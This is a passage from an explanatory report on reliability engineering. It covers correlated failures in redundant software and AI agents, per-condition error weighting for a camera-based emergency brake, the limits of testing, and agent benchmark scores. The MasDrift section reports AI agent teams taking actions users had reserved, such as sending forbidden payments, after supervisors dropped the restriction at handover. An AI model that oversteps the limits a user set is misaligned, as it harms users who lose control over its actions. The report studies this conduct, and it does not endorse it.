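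The reply is convincing about independence, though it can't show what professional programmers would have achieved. Knight and Leveson also did not claim that N-version programming was useless. In their experiment, the average failure rate for groups of three versions was 0.00004, about 17 times lower than for a single version. If failures had been independent, it would have been about 0.000001. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, while independent and equally good versions would have reached about 0.0001. Calculations that assumed independence were therefore too optimistic by a factor of roughly 40 in one experiment and about 2 in the other, so neither provides a correction that an engineer could apply to a new system. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) returns to the idea now that AI can write extra versions cheaply, and notes a later result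 by Hatton that several versions may be worth having even without independence.

### AI agents that fail together

Developers now use AI agents much as engineers use redundant channels. One agent checks another's work, or several vote on an answer. Often the agents are all copies of one model with different instructions.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often such copies fail together. They ran 18,000 two-agent missions on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. The second agent took over from the first, and ordinary code, not another model, scored the results. In 6,000 missions, both agents used the same small model, Mistral Small. One agent failed on 39.4% of these missions and the other on 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but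 both failed on 36.3%. Both agents failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did.

A poor handover from the first agent could explain some of this, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller, secondary tests where the agents never saw each other's output. Replacing the second agent with Gemma, a model from another developer, Google, weakened the link but did not remove it. The two agents still failed together on 33.1% of missions, compared with the 14.0% expected if their failures were independent. Much of the overlap may therefore come from tasks that are hard for any model of this size, just as some parts of the anti-missile program were hard for any student.

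It is less clear whether buying from a different developer helps. In the same experiment, whether different models came from one developer or two made no consistent difference. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models sharing a developer or a base architecture made substantially more similar errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one substitute of each kind in their main test, so their result is weak evidence against such an effect. The 2025 paper also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, which would mean that better models make fewer mistakes but are worse at catching each other's.

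Asking one model the same question many times runs into the same problem. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on voting in competition mathematics, gives the number of effectively independent votes as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3.

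A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of test questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

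*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the arithmetic of protective systems to AI. Three models read pages from the European register of chemicals and listed the official hazard statements for each substance, and a two-out-of-three vote combined their lists. In ten attempts at each of nine substances, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7 times in 87 valid attempts, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 30 times in 90. The vote failed once in 90. Nine substances are too few to tell whether the vote was really worse than the best model, but voting clearly protects a designer who might otherwise pick the worst one.

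The voter can fail as well. If it does so with probability v, and the models outvote the right answer with probability m, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)m,

which is never less than v, however many models vote. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a voter failing 5% of the time would cancel most of the advantage over the middle model. This is not only a theoretical worry. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. Every software problem found in flight tests came from the system that managed the redundancy, while the control software itself worked perfectly.

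Correlated errors can also change which voting rule is best. Suppose a committee of models reviews code. Approving bad code is like a miss, and rejecting good code is like a false trip. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models such committees using votes from 28 language models on four tasks. When errors are correlated, some error remains no matter how large the committee is, and the number of required approvals that minimises expected loss can change. The correlation may also differ between good and bad cases, so measuring it on good code alone wouldn't be enough.

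### When the parts behave differently together

This section has so far assumed that each component keeps the failure rate it had in separate tests. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption can also be wrong. It gave AI agents 600 office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions, for example by asking the agent to prepare a batch of payments but forbidding it to send them. Five models working alone took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks on average. When the same models worked in teams, with supervisors dividing up the job, they did so in 11.7%. The teams also finished more of the required work, 97.1% of tasks compared with about 86%. When the user's restriction was lost or weakened, it was usually at the first handover, when the supervisor restated the task.

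Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano in 0.3%. In supervised teams, the average was 1.0% when every agent was Sol, 9.4% when every agent was Nano, and 24.9% when Sol led and Nano carried out the work. Xu and colleagues explain that Sol often left out the restriction when it passed on a task, but did not take the reserved action itself, whereas Nano took it because it had not seen the restriction. Nobody could have calculated the 24.9% from the two models' separate scores, even after allowing for correlation.

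### What multiplying can justify

Multiplying two channels' miss rates is attractive because it saves testing. About 300 demands without a miss are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a channel misses fewer than one in 100. Showing directly that a pair of channels misses fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a miss. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 gives the same figure with far fewer tests, but we then rely on the assumption that the channels miss independently in place of the tests we skipped.

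Nobody can run those tests for the most demanding systems. American aviation rules require that failures of critical aircraft systems be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't establish independence between software versions at such levels, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

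Separate failure rates justify some claims even without assuming independence. If two parts must both work, the chance that at least one fails is never more than the sum of their failure rates. For the two-out-of-two system, that limit is 0.02, almost the same as the figure from multiplication. If one working part is enough, the chance that both fail can be anything up to the smaller of their failure rates. For one-out-of-two, the range is 0 to 0.01, so separate tests can't guarantee that the second channel makes the system less likely to fail.

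Multiplication can therefore underestimate or overestimate success. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, multiplying the success rates of the two identical agents predicts that a job needing both to succeed would be done on 38% of missions, but both succeeded on 60%. For a job needing only one of them to succeed, multiplication predicts success on 85% of missions, but the true figure was 64%.

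The chance that at least one agent fails is no higher than the sum of the agents' failure rates, but this limit soon becomes too loose to be useful. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, their failure rates add up to 100%, so the limit doesn't guarantee that all four will ever succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by also measuring how often agents succeed together. Four copies of a model all succeeded on 53.3% of 717 missions. From the results for single agents and pairs, they could guarantee a rate of at least 24.6%, with 95% confidence. Adding the results for groups of three raised this to 41.2%.

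Pan and colleagues conclude that engineers shouldn't multiply component reliabilities without evidence of conditional independence, meaning that the failures are unrelated once known shared conditions are accounted for. This evidence has to come from running the parts together, so component suppliers can't provide it by testing their products separately. It also goes out of date. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each of their guarantees to the task mix, model versions and agent arrangement they tested, so an operator who replaces one model needs to test the combination again.

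## From robustness measurements to a safety claim, step by step

A supplier can measure how often a camera model misreads disturbed pictures, but the maker of an emergency brake needs to know how often the brake will fail to prevent an injury. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to get from robustness measurements to a reliability figure, and then to a safety claim. The reliability figure is the probability of misclassification per input, which is the chance that the model gives a wrong answer to the next input it receives in use. It is the classifier's equivalent of a shutdown system's probability of failure on demand. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier, simpler version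 of the method.

### Cells, frequencies and errors

Engineers begin by dividing all possible inputs into small regions, or cells, in which every input should have the same right answer. They estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in use, which is the operational profile, and what share of each cell's inputs the model gets wrong. Then they multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products:

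p = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ.

Here p is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input, m is the number of cells, wᵢ is the chance that the next input comes from cell i, and eᵢ is the share of that cell's inputs that the model gets wrong.

The robustness measurements supply the values of e. If a model gives the right answer for 99.8% of the disturbed pictures in a cell, e is 0.002 for that cell. Only right answers count, so a model that outputs "clear road" for every picture would score badly.

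Their simplest demonstration uses points in a square with sides of length 1. Each point belongs to one of two classes, and points from different classes are at least about 0.004 apart, so they divided the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. They fitted a smooth distribution to the available points to estimate how often points fall in each cell, and estimated the model's error rate in each cell by running it on random points from that cell. A plain average over the cells gave an error rate of 0.30%. Weighting the cells by frequency raised it to 0.49%, because points were common near the border between the classes, where the model made most of its mistakes.

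### An emergency brake in clear weather, rain and glare

An invented emergency brake needs only three cells: clear weather, rain and glare. One input is one encounter with a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and an error means that the camera model fails to recognise it. Suppose 90% of encounters happen in clear weather, 9% in rain and 1% in glare, and that the model's error rates are 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.05. The failure probability per encounter is then

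0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00077,

or about one in 1,300. Only one encounter in a hundred happens in glare, but glare accounts for about two-thirds of the errors.

Now suppose the maker sells the same car in a region with more rain and more low sun, where the frequencies are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05:

0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.15 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00288.

The failure probability has almost quadrupled, although the model and its robustness in each condition are unchanged. The chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without an error falls from 46% to 6%. The supplier can therefore measure the model's robustness without knowing where the car will be driven, but can't state its reliability. Without any information about how often each condition occurs, the supplier can conclude from the three error rates only that the failure probability is between 0.0001 and 0.05.

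Most errors don't hurt anyone. In clear weather the driver will usually see the obstacle and brake, but low sun can dazzle the driver as well as the camera. Suppose an error causes harm with probability 0.001 in clear weather, 0.01 in rain and 0.2 in glare. With the original frequencies, the risk is as follows.

| Conditions | Errors per encounter | Chance that an error causes harm | Harm per million encounters | Share of risk |
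|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.00009 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.1% |
| Rain | 0.00018 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| Glare | 0.00050 | 0.2 | 100 | 98.1% |
| All | 0.00077 | | 101.9 | 100% |

Glare now accounts for about 98% of the risk. The tests under the US braking rule exclude rain and driving towards a low sun, so they would cover only the conditions that account for 0.1% of the risk.

The weighting also changes which improvements are worth making. Halving the error rate in rain would improve reliability about as much as cutting the error rate in glare from 5% to 4%, since the first would prevent 12% of the errors and the second 13%. But the change in rain would prevent less than 1% of the harm, while the change in glare would prevent about 20%.

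Reliability can improve while safety gets worse, as with the stronger pressure tank. Suppose a new model makes no errors in clear weather or rain, but its error rate in glare rises from 5% to 6%. The overall failure probability falls from 0.00077 to 0.0006, but the expected harm rises from 102 to 120 cases per million encounters.

Dong and colleagues get the chances of harm from a hazard analysis of the whole system, because tests of the camera model can't supply them. They count only the errors that matter for safety. If their two classes of points were red and green traffic lights, for example, reading red as green would be critical, but the reverse would only hurt performance. In a case study of an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables, they trace how misreading an object could bring the robot too close to it. They then work backwards from the tolerable rate of such events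 to the error rate they can allow the model.

Needless braking would require a similar sum, with its own error rates and chances of harm. Neither sum would include the case of the cardboard box with a lorry close behind, because both cover only harm that begins with a wrong answer from the model.

### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

Researchers measure robustness in two main ways. A model has worst-case robustness around a picture if no disturbance up to a given size makes it give a wrong answer. Its probabilistic robustness is the chance that it still gives the right answer when disturbances occur at random with stated frequencies. For a cell, this chance is 1 − e, so only probabilistic robustness directly gives the error shares that the calculation needs.

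Suppose a picture has a million possible disturbed versions, all equally likely. One model gets a single version wrong, and another gets 100,000 wrong. Neither is robust in the worst case, but the first has a probabilistic robustness of 0.999999 and the second 0.9. This difference matters a great deal for a brake that has to work in dirt and drizzle. It may matter much less to an attacker, who needs only one version that fools the model and can use it every time.

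Zhao's guide to probabilistic robustness therefore links worst-case robustness to security, and probabilistic robustness to reliability and safety. In the sum, an attacker chooses the frequencies w, so an error share measured with random disturbances can't support a claim about attacks. But this division is slightly too simple, because a safety claim can also need worst-case evidence. If someone can put a misleading sticker on a road sign, for example, the car has to be safe under such attacks too.

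Worst-case evidence can also support a reliability claim. If engineers prove that a model makes no errors in a cell, that cell adds nothing to the sum, however often its inputs occur. Dong and colleagues point out that such proofs usually cover only part of a cell. Engineers can still use them cautiously by counting the rest of the cell as wrong. Proving a whole model robust in this way is rarely realistic, because one bad disturbance of one input refutes the claim.

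A good score on either worst-case or probabilistic robustness doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training methods on 229 image classifiers. Training against worst-case disturbances usually improved both kinds of robustness, with some loss of accuracy on undisturbed pictures, while methods aimed at probabilistic robustness improved worst-case robustness less. In an extreme example from *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), training with random disturbances raised probabilistic robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero.

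### Where the calculation can go wrong

The operational profile is often unknown. Developers tend to collect similar amounts of data for each kind of input so that the model also learns the rare kinds. If someone mistook such a balanced dataset for the brake's profile, glare would make up a third of all encounters and the estimated failure probability would be 0.017, more than 20 times too high. Dong and colleagues assume in their demonstrations that the data reflect actual use, but accept that this may not hold in practice. Engineers can reweight the data, or keep updating the profile from cars on the road. Updating the profile is easier than measuring errors because nobody has to label the pictures by hand.

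Real inputs also have far too many dimensions for anyone to examine every cell. Each of the underwater robot's pictures is 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 196,608 numbers. Even if the range of each number were split only in two, the number of cells would have more than 59,000 digits. Dong and colleagues therefore use another learned model to compress each picture to eight numbers, and estimate the profile from those. They measure errors for only a random sample of cells, each built around an existing picture, so the sample is unlikely to cover conditions that nobody has photographed, such as low sun on a wet road.

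Using a few wide cells, as in the invented example, avoids the problem of numbers but brings back the problem of frequencies. Suppose four-fifths of glare encounters involve mild glare, with an error rate of 1%, and the rest involve severe glare, with an error rate of 21%. The average is the 5% used above. The same model would average 11% in a place where half of the encounters involve severe glare. A supplier and a car maker therefore need to mean the same mixture of mild and severe cases by "glare" before anyone multiplies their figures.

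The right answer may also change within a cell. A picture of a pedestrian standing at the kerb can look almost the same as one of a pedestrian stepping off it, but the brake may need to respond only to the second. When Dong and colleagues find two right answers in one cell, they count every input in it as a failure. This is cautious, but it can greatly inflate the estimated failure probability. If such cells made up 1% of the brake's encounters, they would add 0.01 to an estimate that is otherwise less than 0.001.

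They are less cautious about cells that contain no labelled data. There they treat the model's most common answer as correct, so if the model gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, they count no errors. This may help explain why they estimated an error rate of 0.49% for the points in the square, well below the model's 1.8% error rate on ordinary test points. Dong and colleagues take the low error rate in the cells as a sign that the model is robust.

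Finally, some errors matter only when several occur in a row. The invented brake takes one picture of each obstacle, but a real camera might take 30 a second. Suppose the brake misses an obstacle only if the model gets ten pictures in a row wrong, and that the model gets 5% of pictures wrong in glare. If the errors were independent, the chance that any given ten pictures would all be wrong would be about one in ten trillion. But the sun stays in the same place from one picture to the next, so the errors probably aren't independent. If they came in unbroken runs of 100 pictures, a run would begin about once a minute in glare. The error rate per picture is 5% in both cases, so the calculation gives the same result for both.

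### Extending the calculation to language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply the same weighting to tasks instead of pictures. They group tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and subdomains, such as Python and C++, and weight each by how often users need it. Results from one subdomain help improve the estimates for others in the same domain. They define reliability as the chance of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure. People may disagree about how good a model is before it is tested, so the method starts from a range of assumptions and reports a range of results.

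As with the brake, the mix of tasks can matter more than anything in the model. In their experiments, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who drew nine questions in ten from the easier set would get right answers 87% of the time, and one with the opposite mix 59%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session. AI agents break the method's assumption of independence because a mistake in one step can affect the next. The researchers say that agents need fundamentally different models.

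*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) adds the many ways people word the same task. Earlier researchers found that changing only a prompt's format could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points. Engineers therefore need to know how often users bring each task and how often they phrase it in each way. Generating paraphrases isn't enough, because some may change the task and users may never write others. If the test sample already contains users' own wordings in the right proportions, a separate allowance for wording would count the same variation twice.

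Zhao illustrates the kind of claim this could support with a customer-service model that handles billing disputes. The company would accept the model only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as disclosing private account information. About 120 representative, independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough. But the result would apply only to those customers and that version of the service. The company would need to reassess after material changes to the model, its instructions or the documents it retrieves, or if customers began to use the service differently.

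The judge can introduce errors too. Human reviewers disagree, and AI judges can favour longer answers or their own, so changing the judge can alter a service's measured reliability even if the service hasn't changed. Zhao presents all this as a research programme that nobody has yet validated as a whole. In the 2026 article, Zhao also separates reliability from safety more sharply than in the earlier guide, and says that a reliability claim can't replace a separate argument for safety.

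### What testing alone can show

It might seem simpler to skip the cells and test the finished system in realistic use. This works if the required failure probability isn't too low. Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

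(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the invented brake's failure probability is below 0.00077, the maker would need about 3,900 encounters without an error. A brake whose failure probability was exactly 0.00077 would pass that test one time in twenty, so a brake needs a considerably lower failure probability to be likely to pass.

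For a system that runs continuously, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 divided by the hours of failure-free operation. The usual figure for critical aircraft systems is less than one failure in a billion hours, so showing that a system meets it takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years.

Two papers from 1993 explored this limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an observer believed beforehand. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system will run for a further t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

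t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is one half. Likewise, an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies, which would raise the average to 114,000 years. Some slow systems are easier to test. If a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected time would fall to 1.3 years. But flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length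 would run no faster than normal operation.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't overcome the limit either. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones are harder to find and improve reliability less when fixed. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. The number of bugs fixed is therefore a poor guide to reliability. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of these rare faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

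Cheap computing has since made it possible to run far more tests in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this had changed the details, but thought their basic message still held. With enough simulated tests, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is realistic and the program that checks the results is correct. A billion simulated encounters in glare would be weak evidence if the simulated glare did not affect the simulated camera as real glare affects a real camera.

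### Why engineers combine evidence about parts

If no one can test the whole system for long enough, engineers can test its parts and calculate how the whole would perform. For moderate requirements this can save a lot of work. By the 3/n rule, 300 glare encounters without an error would show that the camera model errs in fewer than 1% of them. Ordinary driving would take about 30,000 encounters of all kinds to include 300 with glare. On a test track, engineers can run the 300 directly and then weight the result by how often glare occurs in ordinary driving.

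They can do the same for clear weather and rain, and add up the weighted upper bounds. If each of the three bounds has 95% confidence and the frequencies are known, the total has at least 85% confidence, since each bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. This calculation lets the supplier measure errors, the car maker measure frequencies, and safety engineers estimate the chances of harm. The separation works only if they all use the same cells and nothing important happens between one encounter and the next.

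Evidence about physical parts can also come from earlier products that used them. Littlewood and Strigini say this approach has worked well for mechanical and electronic systems. But engineers still need a model of how the parts combine, and they often take it from the design. If the designers missed a way for one program to disturb another, the reliability model will probably omit it too.

Such a model may also assume that the parts fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example of three voting programs, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million under that assumption, but could be as high as about 1% without it.

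A good record with earlier projects adds only limited support to a safety claim. If a company's development method has met a requirement n times out of n, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product will miss its target. The calculation also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

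Combining test results, component data and a company's record justifies more confidence than any one of them alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In their example, someone who tests a system for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must more or less believe that before testing starts. In 2011 they denied having set any fixed numerical limit, because what engineers can show depends on the evidence available and on the system, which could be anything from a protection program of a few lines to a national air traffic control system.

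Another option is to design the whole system so that no single program needs such extreme reliability. British guidelines for nuclear plants said that safety assessments should never assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, but the protection system of the Sizewell B power station had to achieve 10⁻⁷. A separate back-up therefore has to supply the remaining factor of 1,000, and engineers need evidence that it won't fail on the same demand as the software.

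## Comparing scores across AI models: do the properties rise and fall together?

Nobody can test one AI model long enough to show that it almost never fails, but testers can easily give many models the same test and compare their scores. If the more accurate models were also more robust and safer, a developer could measure one property and infer the others. The developer would need a separate test for each property if the scores were unrelated.

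The usual measure of such a link is the correlation, r. It runs from −1, where one score falls in a straight line as the other rises, to 1, where both rise together in a straight line. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one score explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. A correlation of 0.4 gives an R² of only 0.16, or 16% of the variation.

### Five scores for 521 image classifiers

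Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, compared 521 models that classify images. They trained 287 of the models themselves, and other researchers had trained the other 234. Each model did one of three tasks: identifying the animal in a wildlife camera image, identifying how land is used in a satellite image, or detecting breast cancer in an image of lymph node tissue.

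Every model received five scores between 0 and 1. Accuracy is the share of right answers on pictures like those in the training data. Robustness to new conditions is accuracy on slightly corrupted pictures and on pictures from other cameras, later years or other hospitals, divided by the accuracy score. Robustness to attack is the same ratio for pictures that an attacker has subtly altered. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The fifth score measures how well a model detects inputs unrelated to its task, such as a satellite picture sent to a model that names animals.

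Corso and colleagues sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted the group's average from each score before calculating correlations. Most pairs of scores were only weakly correlated, with R² below 0.2. The main exception was that better-calibrated models also tended to be more robust to new conditions, in all three jobs. More accurate models tended to be slightly less robust to attack.

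Yet some methods raised several scores at once. Combining the outputs of several models improved every score except the one for detecting foreign inputs, and raised the average of the five scores by about 0.12. Training on randomly altered copies of the pictures raised the average by about 0.08, as did starting from a large model already trained on other pictures. Adding unlabelled pictures gave smaller, less consistent gains. These figures compare the best model from each method with the best ordinary model, so a method with more attempts had more chances to score well.

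Other methods improved only one score. Training models on pictures altered to fool them was the only method that consistently made them more robust to attack, but on the wildlife pictures it reduced both accuracy and robustness to new conditions. A simple adjustment to a trained model's confidence improved its calibration without changing its answers.

The scores were almost independent even though one method could raise four of them, because subtracting each group's average removes the effect of the method. Suppose that combined models score 0.1 higher than single ones on both accuracy and calibration, and that the two scores are otherwise unrelated. The scores will rise together in a plot of all the models, but not in a plot of the differences from the group averages. Developers may therefore improve several scores at once through their choice of method, but they can infer little about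 one score from another when choosing between two models made in the same way.

Whether accurate models are robust also depends on whether "robust" means being right often in difficult conditions or losing little accuracy in them. For the wildlife and satellite pictures, accuracy in new conditions rose quite steadily with ordinary accuracy, but dividing one by the other removes much of this link.

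None of the five scores measures safety. Corso and colleagues say they can't draw general conclusions about safety without knowing the system around the model.

### Scoring agents on everything except success

AI agents can do damage by themselves, for example by refunding the wrong amount, so recent comparisons of agents include safety scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times and was scored on twelve measures in four dimensions.

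| Dimension | Measures | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions in a similar order, and similar costs |
| Robustness | 3 | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or users reword a request |
| Predictability | 3 | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures |
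| Safety | 2 | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

Rabanser and colleagues call all of this reliability, but they deliberately leave out the success rate, the figure closest to reliability in the classical sense. They argue that the classical definition needs an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of tasks and stated operating conditions, and that agents don't yet have any of these.

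The score for consistent outcomes shows what difference this makes. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the consistency score:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The formula is symmetrical between successes and failures, so an agent that succeeds only once also scores 0.36, and one that fails every time scores a perfect 1.

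An agent can therefore become less consistent by getting better. For example, an old agent might always succeed at two of ten tasks and always fail at the other eight, giving it a success rate of 20% and a consistency of 1. A new agent might always succeed at four tasks, including those two, and succeed at each of the other six in three runs out of five. The new agent is at least as good at every task and its success rate is 76%, but its consistency is only 0.42.

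Consistency is still worth measuring separately from success, because two agents can both succeed 60% of the time and fail in different ways. One always fails at the same tasks, which gives it a consistency score of 1. Its owner can find out which tasks those are and give them to a person. The other succeeds in three runs out of five at every task and scores 0.04, so its owner can't plan around the failures.

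The robustness score is a ratio as well:

accuracy under disturbance / ordinary accuracy,

with anything above 1 counted as 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 64% when users reword their requests scores 0.8. One that stays at 20% scores 1, although it gets fewer than a third as many requests right after the rewording. The sums for the emergency brake's failure probability used error rates in each condition, and a ratio like this can't replace them unless the ordinary accuracy comes with it.

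### Why safety is left out of the average

Safety is one of the four dimensions because industries such as aviation and nuclear power set stricter limits on failures that do more harm. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, to mean that an agent does limited harm when it goes wrong in ordinary use, without attackers. Their safety score is 1 minus risk, which they calculate as Pan and colleagues do, by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1.

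Rabanser and colleagues, however, leave safety out of their overall score and average only the other three dimensions. Suppose an agent scores 0.7 on each of those three and causes a catastrophe in one task out of 100, giving it a safety score of 0.99. Its four-way average would be 0.7725, compared with 0.775 for an otherwise identical agent that never broke a rule. Rounded to one decimal place, both averages would be 0.8, which would hide the catastrophes. They therefore report safety separately and treat it as a constraint, so higher scores on the other dimensions can't offset any deterioration in it.

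The safety score is itself an average and has a milder version of the same problem. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, but the separate figures for frequency and severity distinguish the two agents.

### What improved and what did not

Over 24 months of model releases, the average of the three dimensions rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably in newer models. Larger models were generally better than smaller ones at calibration, robustness and safety, but the smaller ones were often equally or more consistent. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the project's website, adds that the same agent can score quite differently on the two sets of tasks.

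Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their runs vary more. The consistency formula may also contribute. A small model that can't do a task fails every time and scores 1, while a larger one that succeeds only some of the time scores close to 0. The researchers give this as the likely reason some models were more consistent on harder GAIA questions than on easier ones.

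Safety and accuracy scores are linked partly because some of the safety rules forbid inaccuracy. The airline rules forbid wrong charges and refunds, and the GAIA rules forbid stating false information as fact. Wrong amounts were the most common violation in the airline tasks. An agent that gets better at arithmetic will break the rule on charges and refunds less often, even if it is no more careful about checking a customer's identity.

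Faulty tests can also make scores move together. Of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks, 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys. An agent that confidently gives the right answer when the key is wrong loses marks for accuracy and also looks overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, predictability and safety improved for almost every agent.

The sample is also small, with only 130 runs per agent (five runs of each of 26 tasks). Even if all the runs were independent and none contained a serious violation, the 3/n rule would show only that the rate is below about 2.3%. The judge was also a language model, GPT-4o, and no one has checked its safety verdicts against human ones.

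A more basic objection is that a good enough agent would need no separate scores. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always says it is certain. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep making harder tests. Their reply seems right for now, although it means that the scores are independent only for imperfect agents.

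### Right once and right every time

Other researchers measure consistency by counting only repeated success, so that an agent can't score well by always failing. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a benchmark of 544 elementary questions, in text and pictures, that tests whether models can answer a question and slight variations of it correctly every time. Google says leading models made significant progress on it in the six months before the launch. A model that was right 95% of the time, independently on each try, would get five tries in a row right only 77% of the time.

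A score of this kind can never be higher than the single-try score, so the two are bound to rise together to some extent. This kind of score is also closer to what most users mean by reliable, since someone who asks an agent to pay a monthly bill wants it paid every month.

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) report how often models succeed on a single attempt and on repeated attempts at harder work. Their benchmark has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits everyone's diet and budget, in workspaces full of realistic and sometimes outdated files. In November 2026 they ran 12 models in five harnesses, the programs that let a model read files and take actions. They ran each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One model did not run in one harness, which left 59 combinations of model and harness and 53,100 runs.

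Agents passed 44.4% of single attempts on average. They passed all three attempts at a task 28.2% of the time, and at least one of three 61.2% of the time. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 44.4% chance of passing, those figures would be about 9% and 83%. The agents were much more consistent than that because they could nearly always do some tasks and hardly ever do others, which a single pass rate doesn't show.

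### Correct but unsafe

ShellBench has separate criteria for correctness and safety. A correctness criterion might be that the agent chose the right restaurant, and a safety criterion might be that it didn't reveal a private note in its reply. Koc and colleagues call a run correct if it meets every correctness criterion, and we can call it unsafe if it fails any safety criterion.

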